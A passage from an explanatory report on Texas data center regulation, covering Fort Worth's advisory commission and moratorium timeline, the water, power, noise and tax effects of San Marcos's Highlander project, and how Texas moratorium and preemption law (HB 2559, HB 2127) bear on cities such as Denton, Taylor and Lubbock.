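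Slattery, an environmental professor at Texas Christian University, chaired the commission as a nonvoting member. He said he was looking for "pragmatists" and did not want the commission to campaign for or against data centers. He picked the community representatives from names council members put forward.

His choices included people from both sides of the dispute. The industry member was Ryan Kuithe, a senior vice president at QTS, which builds and runs data centers. Sharma and Erbe, who had campaigned for the moratorium, also had votes, as did John MacFarlane of the Greater Fort Worth Sierra Club. Other members worked in real estate, engineering, finance and universities, or led local organizations.

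The council's rules also called for one representative from a local electricity provider and one from the Tarrant Regional Water District, but the city's list shows neither affiliation for any of the eleven members. The commission may have lacked firsthand knowledge of electricity and water supply, two of its main subjects, though one member, Nick Fang, heads a water engineering research center at the University of Texas at Arlington.

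The commission studied electricity, water, land use and economic effects. Academics wrote a research brief on each subject, and the members discussed the briefs at six meetings between September 4 and October 27. They then agreed on 19 recommendations, each of which takes effect only if the council acts on it.

Some residents had warned in August that the schedule was too short for thorough research. Less than eight weeks was enough time to review existing research but left little time to collect new evidence in Fort Worth. One recommendation, for instance, was that the city study low-frequency noise at its existing data centers.

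### The November 10 hearing

The commission delivered its final report to the council at a special work session on November 10, a week later than first planned, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Data center commission delivers recommendations to City Council* (2026). The council held the first public hearing on the moratorium the same evening. It does not appear to have voted again on the moratorium by early December. The city has tentatively scheduled a second hearing for January 12, 2027 and the final vote for February 23.

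The delay that Parker predicted has therefore happened. In November the city's old zoning and noise rules still applied to data centers.

The reason for a moratorium has also changed since July. The five signers wanted a pause so that the city could do its research, but the commission finished its work before any pause could begin. A moratorium in February would mainly give the city time to write and adopt the new rules, so the council would have much less need for one if it adopted the rules sooner.

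## What do data centers take from a city, and what do they pay it?

In both cities, people argued mainly about water, electricity, noise and tax revenue, and most of the figures came from people with a stake in the outcome. The figures for Highlander, John Maberry's project in San Marcos, came from Maberry, CyrusOne and their opponents. Fort Worth's came from city staff, who wanted both to protect residents and to gain the industry's economic benefits. The independent estimates of water use cover the whole state, and the best noise measurements come from Virginia.

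### How cooling uses water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat that a cooling system must remove. In evaporative cooling, warm water meets moving air and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, so the operator has to keep replacing the lost water. A closed-loop system circulates the same water through sealed pipes. In KERA News' *Data centers require substantial water, energy* (2026), energy researcher Michael Webber compared this system to a car radiator that the operator fills and seals and may not need to refill for a decade.

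The term "closed loop" can mislead, because data centers usually have one loop inside the building and another outside. The loop around the servers can be sealed while a tower outside still evaporates water. Webber said water use depends largely on whether a data center uses air or water for cooling. Fort Worth's August rule requires closed-loop cooling, and the DCIC later recommended that the city also specify "non-evaporative" cooling.

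The City of Fort Worth estimates average water use on 100 acres of land as follows:

| Use of the land | Gallons a month |
|---|---|
| Data center with closed-loop cooling | 300,000 to 1 million |
| Single-family homes | About 2 million |
| Data center with evaporative cooling | 4 to 6 million |

By these estimates, evaporative cooling uses two to three times as much water as housing on the same land, while closed-loop cooling uses half as much or less. All of these amounts are small for a city like Fort Worth, whose water utility supplies an average of 6.5 billion gallons a month, according to McEachern. Even 6 million gallons is less than 0.1 percent of that. Her slides do not explain how staff arrived at the estimates.

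### Highlander's 25 million gallons

Ma reported that opponents feared Highlander could use more than 25 million gallons a year from local aquifers. For a site of about 200 acres, that is slightly more than 1 million gallons a month per 100 acres, which matches the top of Fort Worth's closed-loop range and is about half the city's figure for housing.

The opponents' number probably came from Maberry's own offer. His restrictive covenant would have capped water use at 75,000 gallons a day, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Maberry Data Center draws water, energy concerns at public hearing* (2026). That works out to 27.4 million gallons a year, which is close to the number opponents used. The developers expected to use only 20,000 to 35,000 gallons a day after a one-time fill of up to 70,000 gallons, according to The Real Deal's *Billion-dollar San Marcos data center revives bid after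 zoning stalemate* (2025).

The table converts each figure to Fort Worth's measure. The last row is the amount that CyrusOne executive Bradd Hout said was already assigned to the land, which had approval for about 470 homes.

| Figure for Highlander's site | Gallons a day | Gallons a month per 100 acres |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 20,000–35,000 | 300,000–530,000 |
| Opponents' figure | About 68,000 | 1.04 million |
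| Cap in the covenant | 75,000 | 1.14 million |
| Water assigned to the land | 170,000 | 2.6 million |

However, the developers did not fully explain their forecast. Hout told residents that the water "goes to flushing the toilets and washing hands", according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Cyrus One Data Center hosts public meeting, met with community backlash* (2025). Residents doubted this, and they had reason to. CyrusOne planned at least 20 direct hires, and 20,000 gallons a day would be 1,000 gallons for each of those 20. Guards and contractors would also use water, but even with 200 people on site, that would be 100 gallons per person.

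Some of it was presumably for something else, such as topping up the cooling system. Hout mentioned "a little bit of makeup water". In February 2025, Maberry had said his team was still working out how much water would evaporate or be lost, according to The University Star's *Companies eye San Marcos for potential data centers*.

The University Star's *Proposed SMTX data centers pose environmental risks* gave an average of about 550,000 gallons a day for large data centers, more than seven times Highlander's cap. That average is a poor guide to a project with an air-cooled closed loop. The article equated the 550,000 gallons with both the daily use of 4,200 people and nearly 12.5 percent of San Marcos' daily water intake, but 4,200 people are only about 6 percent of the city's population.

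### What the comparison with housing misses

The comparison assumes that homes are the alternative, but home builders had shown little interest in Highlander's land. If the land had stayed empty, the data center's water use would have been almost entirely new demand. Acreage is also a rough basis for comparison, because cooling needs depend on how much electricity the servers use, which can differ greatly between data centers on plots of the same size.

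Maberry planned to buy water from Crystal Clear, a separate utility, The University Star reported, so the project would not have drawn on the city's supplies. The developers said the site lay outside the Edwards Aquifer's recharge zone, where rain and streams refill the aquifer. Building outside that zone reduces the risk of polluting the aquifer but not the amount of water a project uses. Fort Worth relies on the Tarrant Regional Water District, which is expected to need additional supplies over the next 50 years, according to the state water plan.

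Monthly averages also don't show demand on peak days. Some cooling systems run without evaporating water for most of the year and switch to evaporation in hot weather, when households are watering their lawns. A utility has to build pipes and pumps large enough for those days. The DCIC recommended allowing this supplemental cooling only if the data center uses water stored on site and needs no extra capacity from the utility.

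The water use of several modest projects can also add up. Three other projects on Francis Harris Lane were under construction or close to approval in February 2026, according to Government Technology's *San Marcos Data Center Loses Key Vote as Hundreds Pack City Hall*. That week Hays County Judge Ruben Becerra, the county's chief elected official, proposed pausing approvals for any project that wanted more than 25,000 gallons a day. Highlander's forecast ranged from below that threshold to above it, and its cap was three times the threshold.

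The largest omission is probably the water used to generate a data center's electricity, which the Texas Tribune (2025) distinguished from the water the center uses for cooling. A gas plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all of Highlander's planned 380 megawatts at full load, they would evaporate about 1.8 million gallons a day, 24 times the covenant's cap. The real figure would be lower, because servers rarely run at full load and wind and solar power need almost no water. Most of this water would also come from wherever the plants are, not from San Marcos. But Mayor Hughson was right to ask about it before voting in February.

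Two independent estimates include both kinds of use. UT Austin's *Data centers are growing in Texas but big questions remain* (2026) puts data centers at less than 1 percent of the state's water use, compared with about 7 percent for manufacturing. The Houston Advanced Research Center estimates their current use at 25 billion gallons a year, according to WaterWorld's *Texas data center expansion poses emerging risks to water resources, report finds*. That is about a third of what Fort Worth's utility supplies annually. The research center's forecast for 2030 ranges from 29 billion to 161 billion gallons, or up to 2.7 percent of the state's water use.

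A range that wide does little to help a city decide on one project. *Data centers use lots of water and power* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reported that Texas officials do not know exactly how much of either data centers use, so state records cannot narrow the range. The DCIC recommended separate meters and public reporting in Fort Worth, which would at least let the city check its own estimates.

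### Electricity

Highlander's demand for electricity was far larger, relative to San Marcos, than its demand for water. The plan called for five buildings of about 76 megawatts each. Bobby Levinski, the Save Our Springs lawyer, told a town hall in February 2026 that the project would use 2.5 times as much power on a peak day as the whole city did. He attributed the figure to the city's director of utilities, the San Marcos Daily Record reported.

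The director, Tyler Hjorth, had spoken at the August 19, 2025 council meeting. The University Star quoted him as saying that 75 megawatts, roughly one building's demand, would equal the use of about 54,000 homes on a typical October day. The paper also paraphrased him as saying that two of the five buildings would use two and a half times the city's all-time peak, whereas Levinski gave that figure for all five.

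The two versions imply very different peak demands for San Marcos. The city's peak is about 60 megawatts if two buildings would draw 2.5 times that amount, and about 152 megawatts if it would take all five. By Hjorth's conversion, 60 megawatts would supply about 43,000 homes on a mild October day. That seems too low for the record demand of a city with more than 70,000 people, a large university and hot summers. Levinski's secondhand version is probably the accurate one, though neither paper gave the city's peak in megawatts.

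Hjorth also said the data center would not compete with San Marcos residents for power. Maberry planned to buy electricity from Pedernales, not from the city. The project could still affect residents through the ERCOT grid, but the city's own utility would not have had to supply another 380 megawatts.

McEachern's June slides gave estimates of water use and tax revenue for Fort Worth but no figure for the electricity that the city's data centers use.

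### Noise

Data center cooling fans run day and night, and backup generators add noise during tests and power cuts. Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, has better evidence on the noise than Texas. Its legislature's audit commission found that data center noise typically ranges from 40 to 59 decibels, Broadband Breakfast reported. That is between the sound of a library and a conversation three feet away.

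By that standard, Maberry's promise on noise was weak. The covenant would have lowered the limit at the property from 85 decibels to 75. McEachern's slides listed a dog barking 50 feet away at 70 decibels and a vacuum cleaner five feet away at 80. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud, so the covenant would have allowed noise about three times as loud as the upper end of Virginia's typical range. In their *Proposed Unified Development Code (UDC) Amendments* (2026), the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance, an environmental group, and Public Citizen, a consumer group, asked San Antonio for much stricter limits at homes, 50 decibels by day and 45 at night.

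A decibel limit can also miss the low hum that many neighbors complain about. The usual scale, dBA, gives less weight to low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them, but low-frequency sound passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched sound. Kyle Hart of the National Parks Conservation Association told EESI, an environmental policy institute, that data center noise is difficult to measure with a decibel meter because of its low frequency.

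Measurements in Prince William County, Virginia, partly support both residents and operators. In February 2025, Nelson Acoustical (2025) found low-frequency tones near homes that people could probably hear indoors, but not at levels associated with vibrations they could feel. It suggested that neighbors may have learned to recognize the sound when the data center was louder, and that they might also mistake similar traffic noise for it.

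In May, after several days of monitoring in another neighborhood, Nelson Acoustical could not separate the data center's noise from traffic noise. It estimated that overall indoor levels were acceptable for sleep but called the low-frequency noise borderline at night. A careful acoustic study can therefore confirm that people hear noise without showing how much of it comes from a data center.

Fort Worth has less evidence. The city received few complaints about its data centers over five years, according to FOX 4's *Fort Worth considers data center zoning rules in response to residents' concerns*. This is mildly reassuring, but residents had little reason to complain to the city because its sound limits exempt industrial districts. The record also covers only existing sites, and a new campus beside homes could be different. The DCIC's proposed pilot study of low-frequency noise would provide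 better evidence.

### Backup generators and air

The air pollution from a data center depends mostly on how it gets its power. A project on the grid usually keeps diesel or gas generators for emergencies and runs them briefly for tests, while a project with its own gas plant burns fuel all the time. The Real Deal noted that people had confused Highlander with a gas-powered data center planned nearby, which may have made Highlander seem more polluting than it was.

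State permits reflect this difference. TCEQ, the state environmental agency, can cover emergency generators with a "permit by rule", a standard authorization for smaller sources. Large sources need a fuller review, and the largest need a federal Title V operating permit. The Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance and Public Citizen argued that some data centers avoid the stricter permits by applying in phases, starting small and expanding later. They asked San Antonio to require the strictest applicable permit.

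Their argument is about permits and does not establish how much pollution neighbors breathe. Many generators running at once during a long power cut could affect air quality, even if each one runs only a few hours a year. The DCIC recommended that Fort Worth make information about generators easy to find and study how clusters of them affect air quality.

### Property tax

Fort Worth's data centers generated $83 million in gross city property tax over five years, or about $16.6 million a year, according to McEachern. City staff calculated that the 2024 revenue equaled what the city collects from roughly 8,300 average single-family homes. Based on projects already in progress, they projected that annual tax revenue from data centers would equal that from more than 22,700 homes by 2030.

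"Gross" means before the city subtracts any tax breaks. McEachern's slides do not include the amount of those breaks, so the city could have kept much less than $83 million. But the comparison with homes may understate the benefit, because the people in 8,300 homes need police, parks and libraries, while staff expected data centers to have little effect on city services.

The 2030 projection is less certain than the past revenue. Much of a data center's value is in its computers, which Texas taxes as business property. They lose value quickly, so revenue falls unless the owner keeps replacing them. Fort Worth staff proposed requiring companies that receive tax breaks to maintain a minimum value of such property throughout the agreement, apparently to address this risk.

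San Marcos estimated the annual revenue from a data center at three possible values, as Million (2026), in *San Marcos data center talks return*, reported:

| Who collects the tax | If worth $500 million | If worth $1 billion | If worth $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | $3.26 million | $6.52 million | $9.77 million |
| School district | $5.07 million | $10.15 million | $15.23 million |
| County and road district | $1.96 million | $3.93 million | $5.89 million |

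Highlander's taxable value could have been much lower than the $1.5 billion Maberry planned to invest, especially as the equipment aged. At $1.5 billion, the city's share of the tax revenue would have covered three-quarters of the $13 million budget shortfall it expected by 2029, but at $500 million it would have covered only a quarter. The school district probably would not have kept all its new revenue, because Texas reduces state aid to districts as their taxable property grows.

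Data center developers in Fort Worth also pay the full cost of extending water pipes to their sites, plus impact fees and a connection charge based on expected demand. San Marcos would not have sold water or electricity to Highlander, which planned to buy both elsewhere, so the city would have gained mainly from property tax.

### Jobs and tax breaks

Highlander would have created few permanent jobs for its size. CyrusOne expected about 20 people to work on site, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *$1.5B data center moves forward to council* (2026). That is about one job for every $75 million invested. Hout said that data centers also rely on contractors and that most of the jobs do not require a college degree. CyrusOne had 288 direct employees in Texas.

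Construction would have employed more people for a limited time. Members of Laborers Local 1095, an Austin union, supported the project because Maberry had committed in writing to use union labor. In Fort Worth, McEachern listed investment and tax revenue as benefits of data centers, but not jobs.

Texas cities and counties are forgoing $1 billion in taxes from data centers in exchange for few job guarantees (Cobler, 2026, *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers*). The lack of guarantees weakens the usual case for tax breaks, since cities often justify them by the jobs a company will bring. In Fort Worth, McEachern proposed capping tax breaks at 50 percent of the tax revenue a project generates, the share that Edged had sought for its data center at Veale Ranch.

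A tax break can pay for itself if it attracts a data center that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, because even half of a large tax bill is revenue the city would not have had. If the company would have come anyway, the city loses the taxes it waived. The DCIC recommended that Fort Worth be more open about how it decides whether a company would have come without the tax break, which economists call a "but-for" test. Companies have an incentive to say they are considering other cities, and staff proposed that they show they have several viable sites before the council offers them anything.

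## How does a development moratorium work under Texas law?

Subchapter E of chapter 212 of the Texas Local Government Code sets the conditions for a city moratorium. The Legislature tightened them in 2025 with HB 2559, and a city now needs at least 88 days between its first public notice and a final vote. Fort Worth's calendar allows 196 days between the council's first and last votes on a moratorium that would last 90 days, or 180 if the council extends it.

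### Which property the law covers

Subchapter E applies to constructing or altering residential and commercial buildings and to subdividing land for them. It defines commercial property as land authorized for any use other than houses, apartments, heavy industry or quarries. A data center site in a light industrial or business district is therefore commercial property.

It is less clear whether the subchapter applies to heavy industrial land, because it covers only moratoriums that affect residential or commercial property. A home-rule city could argue that it may pause building on heavy industrial land without following the subchapter, since it needs no grant of power from the Legislature. A developer could reply that heavy industrial districts often allow lighter uses, which would make the land commercial under the subchapter's definition. Fort Worth has avoided this dispute by following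 the full procedure.

The subchapter applies to cities but not counties, so Hill County, south of Fort Worth, could not rely on its procedure. The county rescinded its moratorium in June after a developer sued for $100 million, The Texas Tribune reported.

### What a city has to show

A city must justify a moratorium with written findings, based on reasonably available information. It can do this on any of three grounds.

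One ground for a moratorium is a shortage of "essential public facilities", which means water, sewer and storm drainage facilities and street improvements. The city has to identify which of these are near, at or beyond capacity and how much of that capacity it has already committed to the affected development. It also has to limit the moratorium to the areas where a shortage would occur.

A city can instead show a significant need for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. It then needs evidence that existing rules are inadequate and that alternatives to a moratorium are unsatisfactory. It must also have already approved a work plan and schedule for solving the problem.

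The remaining ground applies only to commercial property and doesn't require a shortage. The city must show that its existing rules cannot prevent new development from harming public health, safety or welfare. In its findings, it must describe the harm, the area and types of property covered, and what the new rules are meant to achieve.

Fort Worth would struggle to prove a water shortage, because even a data center with evaporative cooling would use less than 0.1 percent of the water the city's utility supplies. It has a much stronger case on the commercial ground. The city has no zoning standards for data centers and exempts industrial districts from its maximum sound levels, so it can plausibly say that its rules are inadequate. But if the council adopts new zoning and noise rules before the final vote, it will remove most of the evidence for that finding.

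Complaints about the electric grid would add little to the case for a moratorium. The City of Fort Worth tells residents that a moratorium cannot regulate matters outside the city's authority or prohibit a lawful land use.

### Hearings, readings and the final vote

The council must hold two public hearings at least 30 days apart. At least 30 days before each hearing, the city must publish a notice in a newspaper and send it by certified mail to anyone who formally asked for such notices in the previous two years.

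Within 12 days after the second hearing, the council must begin its final decision with a first reading of the ordinance. The second reading must come at least 28 days later. At that reading, three-fourths of all council members must vote for the moratorium, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against it.

Those three waiting periods (30, 30 and 28 days) add up to the 88-day minimum. The City of San Antonio's *City Council Discusses Moratorium on Data Center Construction* also estimated that the process takes about three months.

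Fort Worth began the process on August 11, 2026. If it had published a notice the next day and used the shortest intervals the law allows, it could have voted on the moratorium around November 8, but it held its first hearing on November 10. The council had told staff to hold the hearing by that date, which gave the DCIC time to finish its study. The 63 days between the hearings and the 42 days between the readings are also longer than the law requires.

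The city's page gives two dates for the final vote, February 16 and February 23, 2027. February 23 is almost certainly the current one. The earlier date appears in a passage that still refers to the November hearing as a future event. Also, a moratorium adopted on February 16 would expire on May 17, one day before the council plans to consider an extension. A moratorium adopted on February 23 would expire on May 24, the expiration date the city gives.

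The law is less clear about how long a council may take to finish. A council that fails to adopt the ordinance "within the period prescribed" loses the right to do so, but the subchapter sets only a deadline for the first reading and a minimum gap between readings, with no maximum. Fort Worth plans its first reading for January 12, the same evening as the second hearing, so it should meet the 12-day deadline. A developer might still argue that 42 days between readings is too long.

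### What HB 2559 changed

Before September 2025 a city could stop taking applications almost as soon as it announced a moratorium. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2559* (2025) shows the old wording beside the new:

| | Before September 1, 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper notice | 4 days before a hearing | At least 30 days before |
| Temporary pause during the process | Began on the fifth business day after notice | None |
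| Council's decision | Within 12 days of the first hearing | Begins within 12 days of the second hearing |
| Gap between readings | At least 4 days | At least 28 days |
| Votes needed | No special majority | Three-fourths of all members |
| 90-day term, 180-day limit and two-year bar | Only for moratoriums on the commercial ground | For every moratorium |

The most important change is the loss of the temporary pause. Under the old law, Fort Worth could have published its notice on August 12 and stopped accepting applications for site plans and building permits on August 19. Now it has to keep accepting them until the final vote.

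Representative Jared Patterson, a Republican from Frisco, wrote the bill. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, H.B. 2559*, he argued that having different procedures for residential and commercial property denied developers equitable due process and transparency. That explains why the bill gave every moratorium the same time limits, but not why it made cities wait three months before any pause. The longer wait helps developers much more than the uniform rules do. The House passed the bill 127–17 and the Senate 26–5.

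Lawmakers moved in the opposite direction on rezoning that year. Rubin (2025) told city attorneys in *Did the Legislature Pull Cities Out of their Comfort Zone* that another bill ended cities' power to require, by ordinance, a three-fourths council vote for a zoning change that the zoning commission opposes. A future San Marcos council might therefore be able to repeal the data center ban by a simple majority even if its planning commission objected.

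HB 2559 has made a moratorium a poor way for a city to get time to write new rules. A council that already has its zoning commission's report can change its zoning after a hearing with a little more than two weeks' notice. If a city already has draft rules, as Fort Worth did in July, adopting them can be quicker than adopting a moratorium.

### How long it lasts

A moratorium expires on the 90th day after the council adopts it. To extend it, the council must hold another public hearing, with newspaper notice at least 15 days ahead, and adopt new findings. The findings must identify the remaining problem, describe reasonable progress toward solving it, set a definite end date and summarize evidence that the city will be finished by then. Fort Worth has tentatively scheduled this step for May 18, and an extension would run until August 22, 2027.

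The three-fourths requirement applies to the ordinance that imposes the moratorium. The section on extensions does not repeat it, so six of Fort Worth's eleven council members might be enough to extend a moratorium that needed nine votes to begin. The city's calendar mentions a supermajority for the February vote but not for the May vote.

No moratorium may last more than 180 days in total. San Marcos's ban has no end date, and State Senator Paul Bettencourt argues that it therefore violates HB 2559.

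After a moratorium expires, the city must wait two years before adopting another that addresses the same harm, affects the same type of property or affects the same area. Any one of these overlaps is enough, so the restriction is broader than the bar on a second data center moratorium that Fort Worth describes. If the first moratorium covered the whole city, a later pause on warehouses or apartments anywhere in Fort Worth would affect the same area. Read literally, the law would then prevent the council from pausing any other kind of development until at least May 2029.

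The city also tells residents that it must adopt new regulations by the end of a moratorium. Subchapter E sets no penalty for missing that deadline. If the city missed it, the moratorium would still end, and developers could again apply under the rules then in force.

### What a moratorium cannot stop

Subchapter E protects projects already under way. A moratorium cannot affect rights a developer has acquired under chapter 245 of the Local Government Code, the state's vested-rights law, or stop the city from accepting and processing applications for those projects. It also cannot delay a zoning application filed before the moratorium takes effect.

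Like a permit application, a plat (a map dividing land into lots) or a development plan can secure the existing rules under chapter 245 if it gives the city fair notice of what the developer intends to build. When a project needs a series of permits, the rules in force at the first filing govern all of them. A developer who files in January can therefore get a building permit the next year under the January rules. A city can end this protection for a project that has made no progress, but generally only after five years.

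One exception in the law covers zoning rules that do not affect features such as property classification, lot size, lot coverage or building size. Another exception, for rules on utility connections, may help Fort Worth apply its August requirement for closed-loop cooling to projects that are otherwise exempt from new standards.

A zoning application protects a developer much less than a permit application does. The city must process it during the moratorium, but the council can still reject it. Even if the council approved the rezoning in March, the moratorium might block a permit application the developer had not yet filed, because subchapter E does not clearly protect it. Fort Worth interprets the exemption more broadly, as covering the whole project.

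Edged and Black Mountain both have industrial zoning, but the site plan Black Mountain filed probably gives it vested rights on the land the plan covers. A moratorium also could not delay Black Mountain's pending requests to rezone more land.

However, zoning alone does not create a vested right. If Edged has not yet filed a plat, site plan or permit application, it would need to file one before February 23 to be sure of avoiding the pause.

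A moratorium would not affect the one data center under construction. The city does not give application dates for the four proposed inside its limits, so it is unclear how many a moratorium would cover.

### Does six months' notice invite early filings?

A moratorium almost certainly gives developers a reason to file early, and the rules that follow it may give them a stronger one. The DCIC recommended keeping data centers at least 350 feet from homes and other sensitive places, seven times the largest setback that current standards require beside homes. For a billion-dollar project, preparing an early application is cheap compared with losing that much usable land.

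To take advantage of this, a developer needs a site and a plan definite enough to give the city fair notice. Fort Worth's requirement for proof of an approved grid connection should also keep out many speculative projects, because approval can take a long time. But it would do little to stop companies that have already arranged their power, which are the most likely to build.

The moratorium is only one source of this incentive. Developers could also have expected stricter rules from the staff proposals in June, and they can use the old standards until the council adopts new ones or imposes a pause. But the council announced its intentions in August and scheduled the final vote for late February, giving developers more than twice the warning that HB 2559 requires.

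### Denton's faster pause

Denton, a city north of Fort Worth, started at about the same time and has already finished. Its council voted 4–3 in early August to proceed (McPhate, 2026, *Denton moves toward data center moratorium; City Council weighs stricter development rules*). The city's August 18 agenda included a resolution setting the schedule for notice and hearings (City of Denton, 2026). Denton held the first hearing on September 22 (McPhate, 2026, *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium*).

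Denton's council unanimously adopted the moratorium on December 1. *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments* (Pearce, 2026) and *Denton passes 90-day moratorium on new data center developments* (FOX 4, 2026) both confirm the vote. The table compares the two cities' schedules. Denton's dates for the second hearing and first reading are calculated from the legal minimums, and its expiry date is calculated from the 90-day term.

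| Step | Denton | Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution to begin | August 18, 2026 | August 11, 2026 |
| First hearing | September 22 | November 10 |
| Second hearing | Between October 22 and November 3 | January 12, 2027 |
| First reading | By November 3 | January 12 |
| Final vote | December 1 | February 23 |
| Expiry | March 1, 2027 | May 24 |
| Expiry if extended | May 30 | August 22 |

Denton took 105 days, and its first 90 days will probably end less than a week after Fort Worth votes on whether to begin.

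The moratorium passed 6–0, according to a KERA News report quoted in the newsletter *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26* (Isom's Morning Coffee, 2026). It needed a three-fourths majority, which is six votes on a seven-member council, so one more absence or a single vote against would have defeated it. The 4–3 majority from August would have fallen two votes short. Unless the council's membership changed in the meantime, at least two of the three members who voted no in August must have voted yes in December.

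KERA News attributed the pause to a shortage of water, electricity and other resources. A water shortage is one of the grounds in subchapter E, but electricity is not on its list of essential public facilities. Denton could try to treat electricity as another public facility, since the city owns its electric utility, or rely on the broader ground for commercial property. The Dallas Focal's *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026) listed the council's concerns as utility costs, environmental impacts and grid reliability, which would fit the commercial ground better than the ground for a shortage of pipes or treatment capacity.

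The city's reason for a moratorium affects how easily a developer can get around it. The city must always let permit applicants ask for a waiver, by claiming a right under a development agreement or by paying for the facilities that are in short supply. The council has to vote on the request within 10 days but does not have to grant it. A data center company could probably afford to offer a new water line, but if the city's reason is weak zoning rules, there is no missing facility to pay for.

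Denton's moratorium may also be easier to challenge outside the city limits. The August agenda described a pause within the city limits, and Pearce described the final version the same way. But KERA News reported that it also covers the areas where Denton provides water, wastewater and electric service. A city can set conditions on its own utility service beyond its boundaries, but it has much less power to stop development there.

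The moratorium does not affect the two data centers that Denton had already approved. One belongs to Core Scientific, which faces state enforcement over excessive emissions and a missing federal air permit. By September the company was interested in more land in Denton. The moratorium could delay an expansion there, unless Core Scientific filed for it before December 1 or the expansion counts as part of an already vested project.

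### Taylor's petition

In Taylor, northeast of Austin, residents tried to act without waiting for the council. The Halt Taylor Data Center Coalition opposed a $1 billion, 135,000-square-foot data center that Blueprint Projects planned for the city's South Side. On June 11, 2026, the coalition delivered a petition with more than 1,400 signatures (Zuvanich, 2026, *Petition powers forward*).

The Taylor petition proposed an ordinance that would have removed data centers from every existing zoning district and blocked approvals until the city created a special district for digital infrastructure. It needed 1,000 valid signatures. Under the city's charter, the ordinance would go to voters on November 3 if the council did not adopt it as written, according to Taylor Press' *Petition targeting data centers powers forward* (2026).

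On July 9 the City of Taylor announced that the measure would not go on the ballot. Mayor Pro Tem Kelly Cmerek said that Texas law does not allow voters to enact or change zoning, and that the decision was "not a judgment on those concerns" (FOX 7 Austin, *City of Taylor discuss citizen-led ordinance on proposed data center*).

The city's legal position looks strong. Chapter 211 lets the voters of a home-rule city decide whether to adopt zoning or repeal all of it, but not amend it one use at a time. The rule also has a practical reason, because an election on a petition would skip the commission report, notice and hearing that a zoning change requires.

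Calling the measure a moratorium would probably not have made it valid. The block on approvals had no fixed end date, and it would have taken effect without the findings, hearings and supermajority that subchapter E requires.

The same objection applies to a petition in Lubbock, in northwest Texas, for a moratorium rather than a zoning change. The Texas Tribune reported that the petition had nearly 2,500 signatures and that organizers could take it to the ballot if the council refused. Even if voters had approved it, the city would have had to explain how it could adopt a moratorium without following the steps in state law. On September 22 the council itself began the statutory process for a 90-day pause on large-scale data centers (Larned, 2026, *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium*).

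Opponents in Taylor had also sued, arguing that a previous owner had donated the land for a park. Pamela Griffin, a founder of the coalition, was part of the lawsuit, and her family owns property next to the site. A state district judge ruled that the project could proceed, and in June its critics were considering further legal action.

Taylor is now rewriting its development code to cover data centers and other digital infrastructure. Blueprint may be able to avoid the new rules. The city approved an Employment Center Plan for its site in 2025, and if that plan gave fair notice of a data center, the company can argue that its rights vested a year before the petition. If not, it could still try to secure vested rights by applying for a plat before the new code takes effect.

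## Can a citywide zoning ban survive a lawsuit?

The San Marcos ban has a reasonable chance in court, though no Texas court appears to have ruled on one like it. State Senator Paul Bettencourt argues that it violates HB 2127 and HB 2559. Both arguments look weak, because HB 2127 does not clearly cover zoning and HB 2559 deals with temporary pauses. A harder question is whether a Texas city may exclude a lawful business from all of its land. For now, the ban's best protection is that no developer had a project in the city for it to stop.

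### Does HB 2127 cover zoning?

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2127* bars cities from making or enforcing rules in any "field of regulation that is occupied by a provision" of any of eight state codes, unless another statute expressly authorizes it. The codes are Agriculture, Business and Commerce, Finance, Insurance, Labor, Natural Resources, Occupations, and Property. Any ordinance that breaks this rule is void.

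A plaintiff would therefore have to find a provision in one of those eight codes that occupies the field of data center siting, and none obviously does. The Property Code covers matters such as leases, liens and homeowners' associations, and the Natural Resources Code covers oil, gas and public land. The Business and Commerce Code contains the state's 2025 artificial intelligence law, which bars local rules on the use of AI systems, but San Marcos regulates the building regardless of what software its servers run.

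HB 2127 does not list the codes that contain the state laws affecting data centers most. SB 6, which covers connecting large users to the grid, is mainly in the Utilities Code. The rules on water are mostly in the Water Code, and those on air permits are in the Health and Safety Code.

A plaintiff could try to define the field much more broadly, as commerce or the use of property. The act does not define "field" generally, though it gives examples for two codes, including work breaks under the Labor Code and evictions under the Property Code. But zoning always determines where businesses may go, so defining the field as commerce would put much of every zoning code in Texas at risk. A court would probably expect the Legislature to say so if it wanted that result.

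Texas courts are reluctant to find that state law overrides a home-rule city's ordinance. According to the City of Houston's *Original Petition Challenging HB 2127* (2023), the party claiming preemption has to show a direct conflict and an intent to preempt with "unmistakable clarity". Houston was arguing its own case, but the phrase comes from Texas Supreme Court decisions. Courts try to give effect to both state and local rules where they can coexist, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2023).

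Laredo banned stores from handing out most plastic and paper bags. The Texas Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2018 because a state law on solid waste specifically forbade cities to restrict the sale or use of containers and packages. Texas has no similar law about data centers.

If a court found that state law occupies the field, San Marcos could still rely on HB 2127's exception for regulations that state law expressly authorizes. Chapter 211 lets a city regulate the location and use of buildings for business and industry. HB 2127 also protects a home-rule city's power to impose any regulation that a general-law city may impose, and general-law cities have the same zoning power under chapter 211.

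A developer could answer that chapter 211 authorizes cities to regulate a use, not to eliminate it. The word "regulate" gives that argument some support, but zoning has always included prohibiting some uses in some districts, and the chapter has no general rule that every lawful use must be allowed somewhere. Lawmakers tend to write limits on zoning into the chapter itself. In 2025, for example, the Texas Legislature barred certain college towns from using zoning to limit how many people live in a home based on their age, occupation or relationship to each other. San Marcos, the home of Texas State University, appears to be one of those towns.

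Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more cautious. He told Ma that HB 2127 "theoretically pulled back home rule authority" and stops cities from going further than the state does. That fits the law's purpose, but its operative text is narrower. The state has no rules on where in a city a data center may go, so San Marcos has not exceeded any state standard on siting.

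HB 2127 also requires every city ordinance to be consistent with state law, whichever code the law is in. The state constitution already requires mostly the same thing. A plaintiff could use this requirement to argue that a ban conflicts with the Water Code or HB 2559, but would still have to show the inconsistency.

### Who may sue under HB 2127

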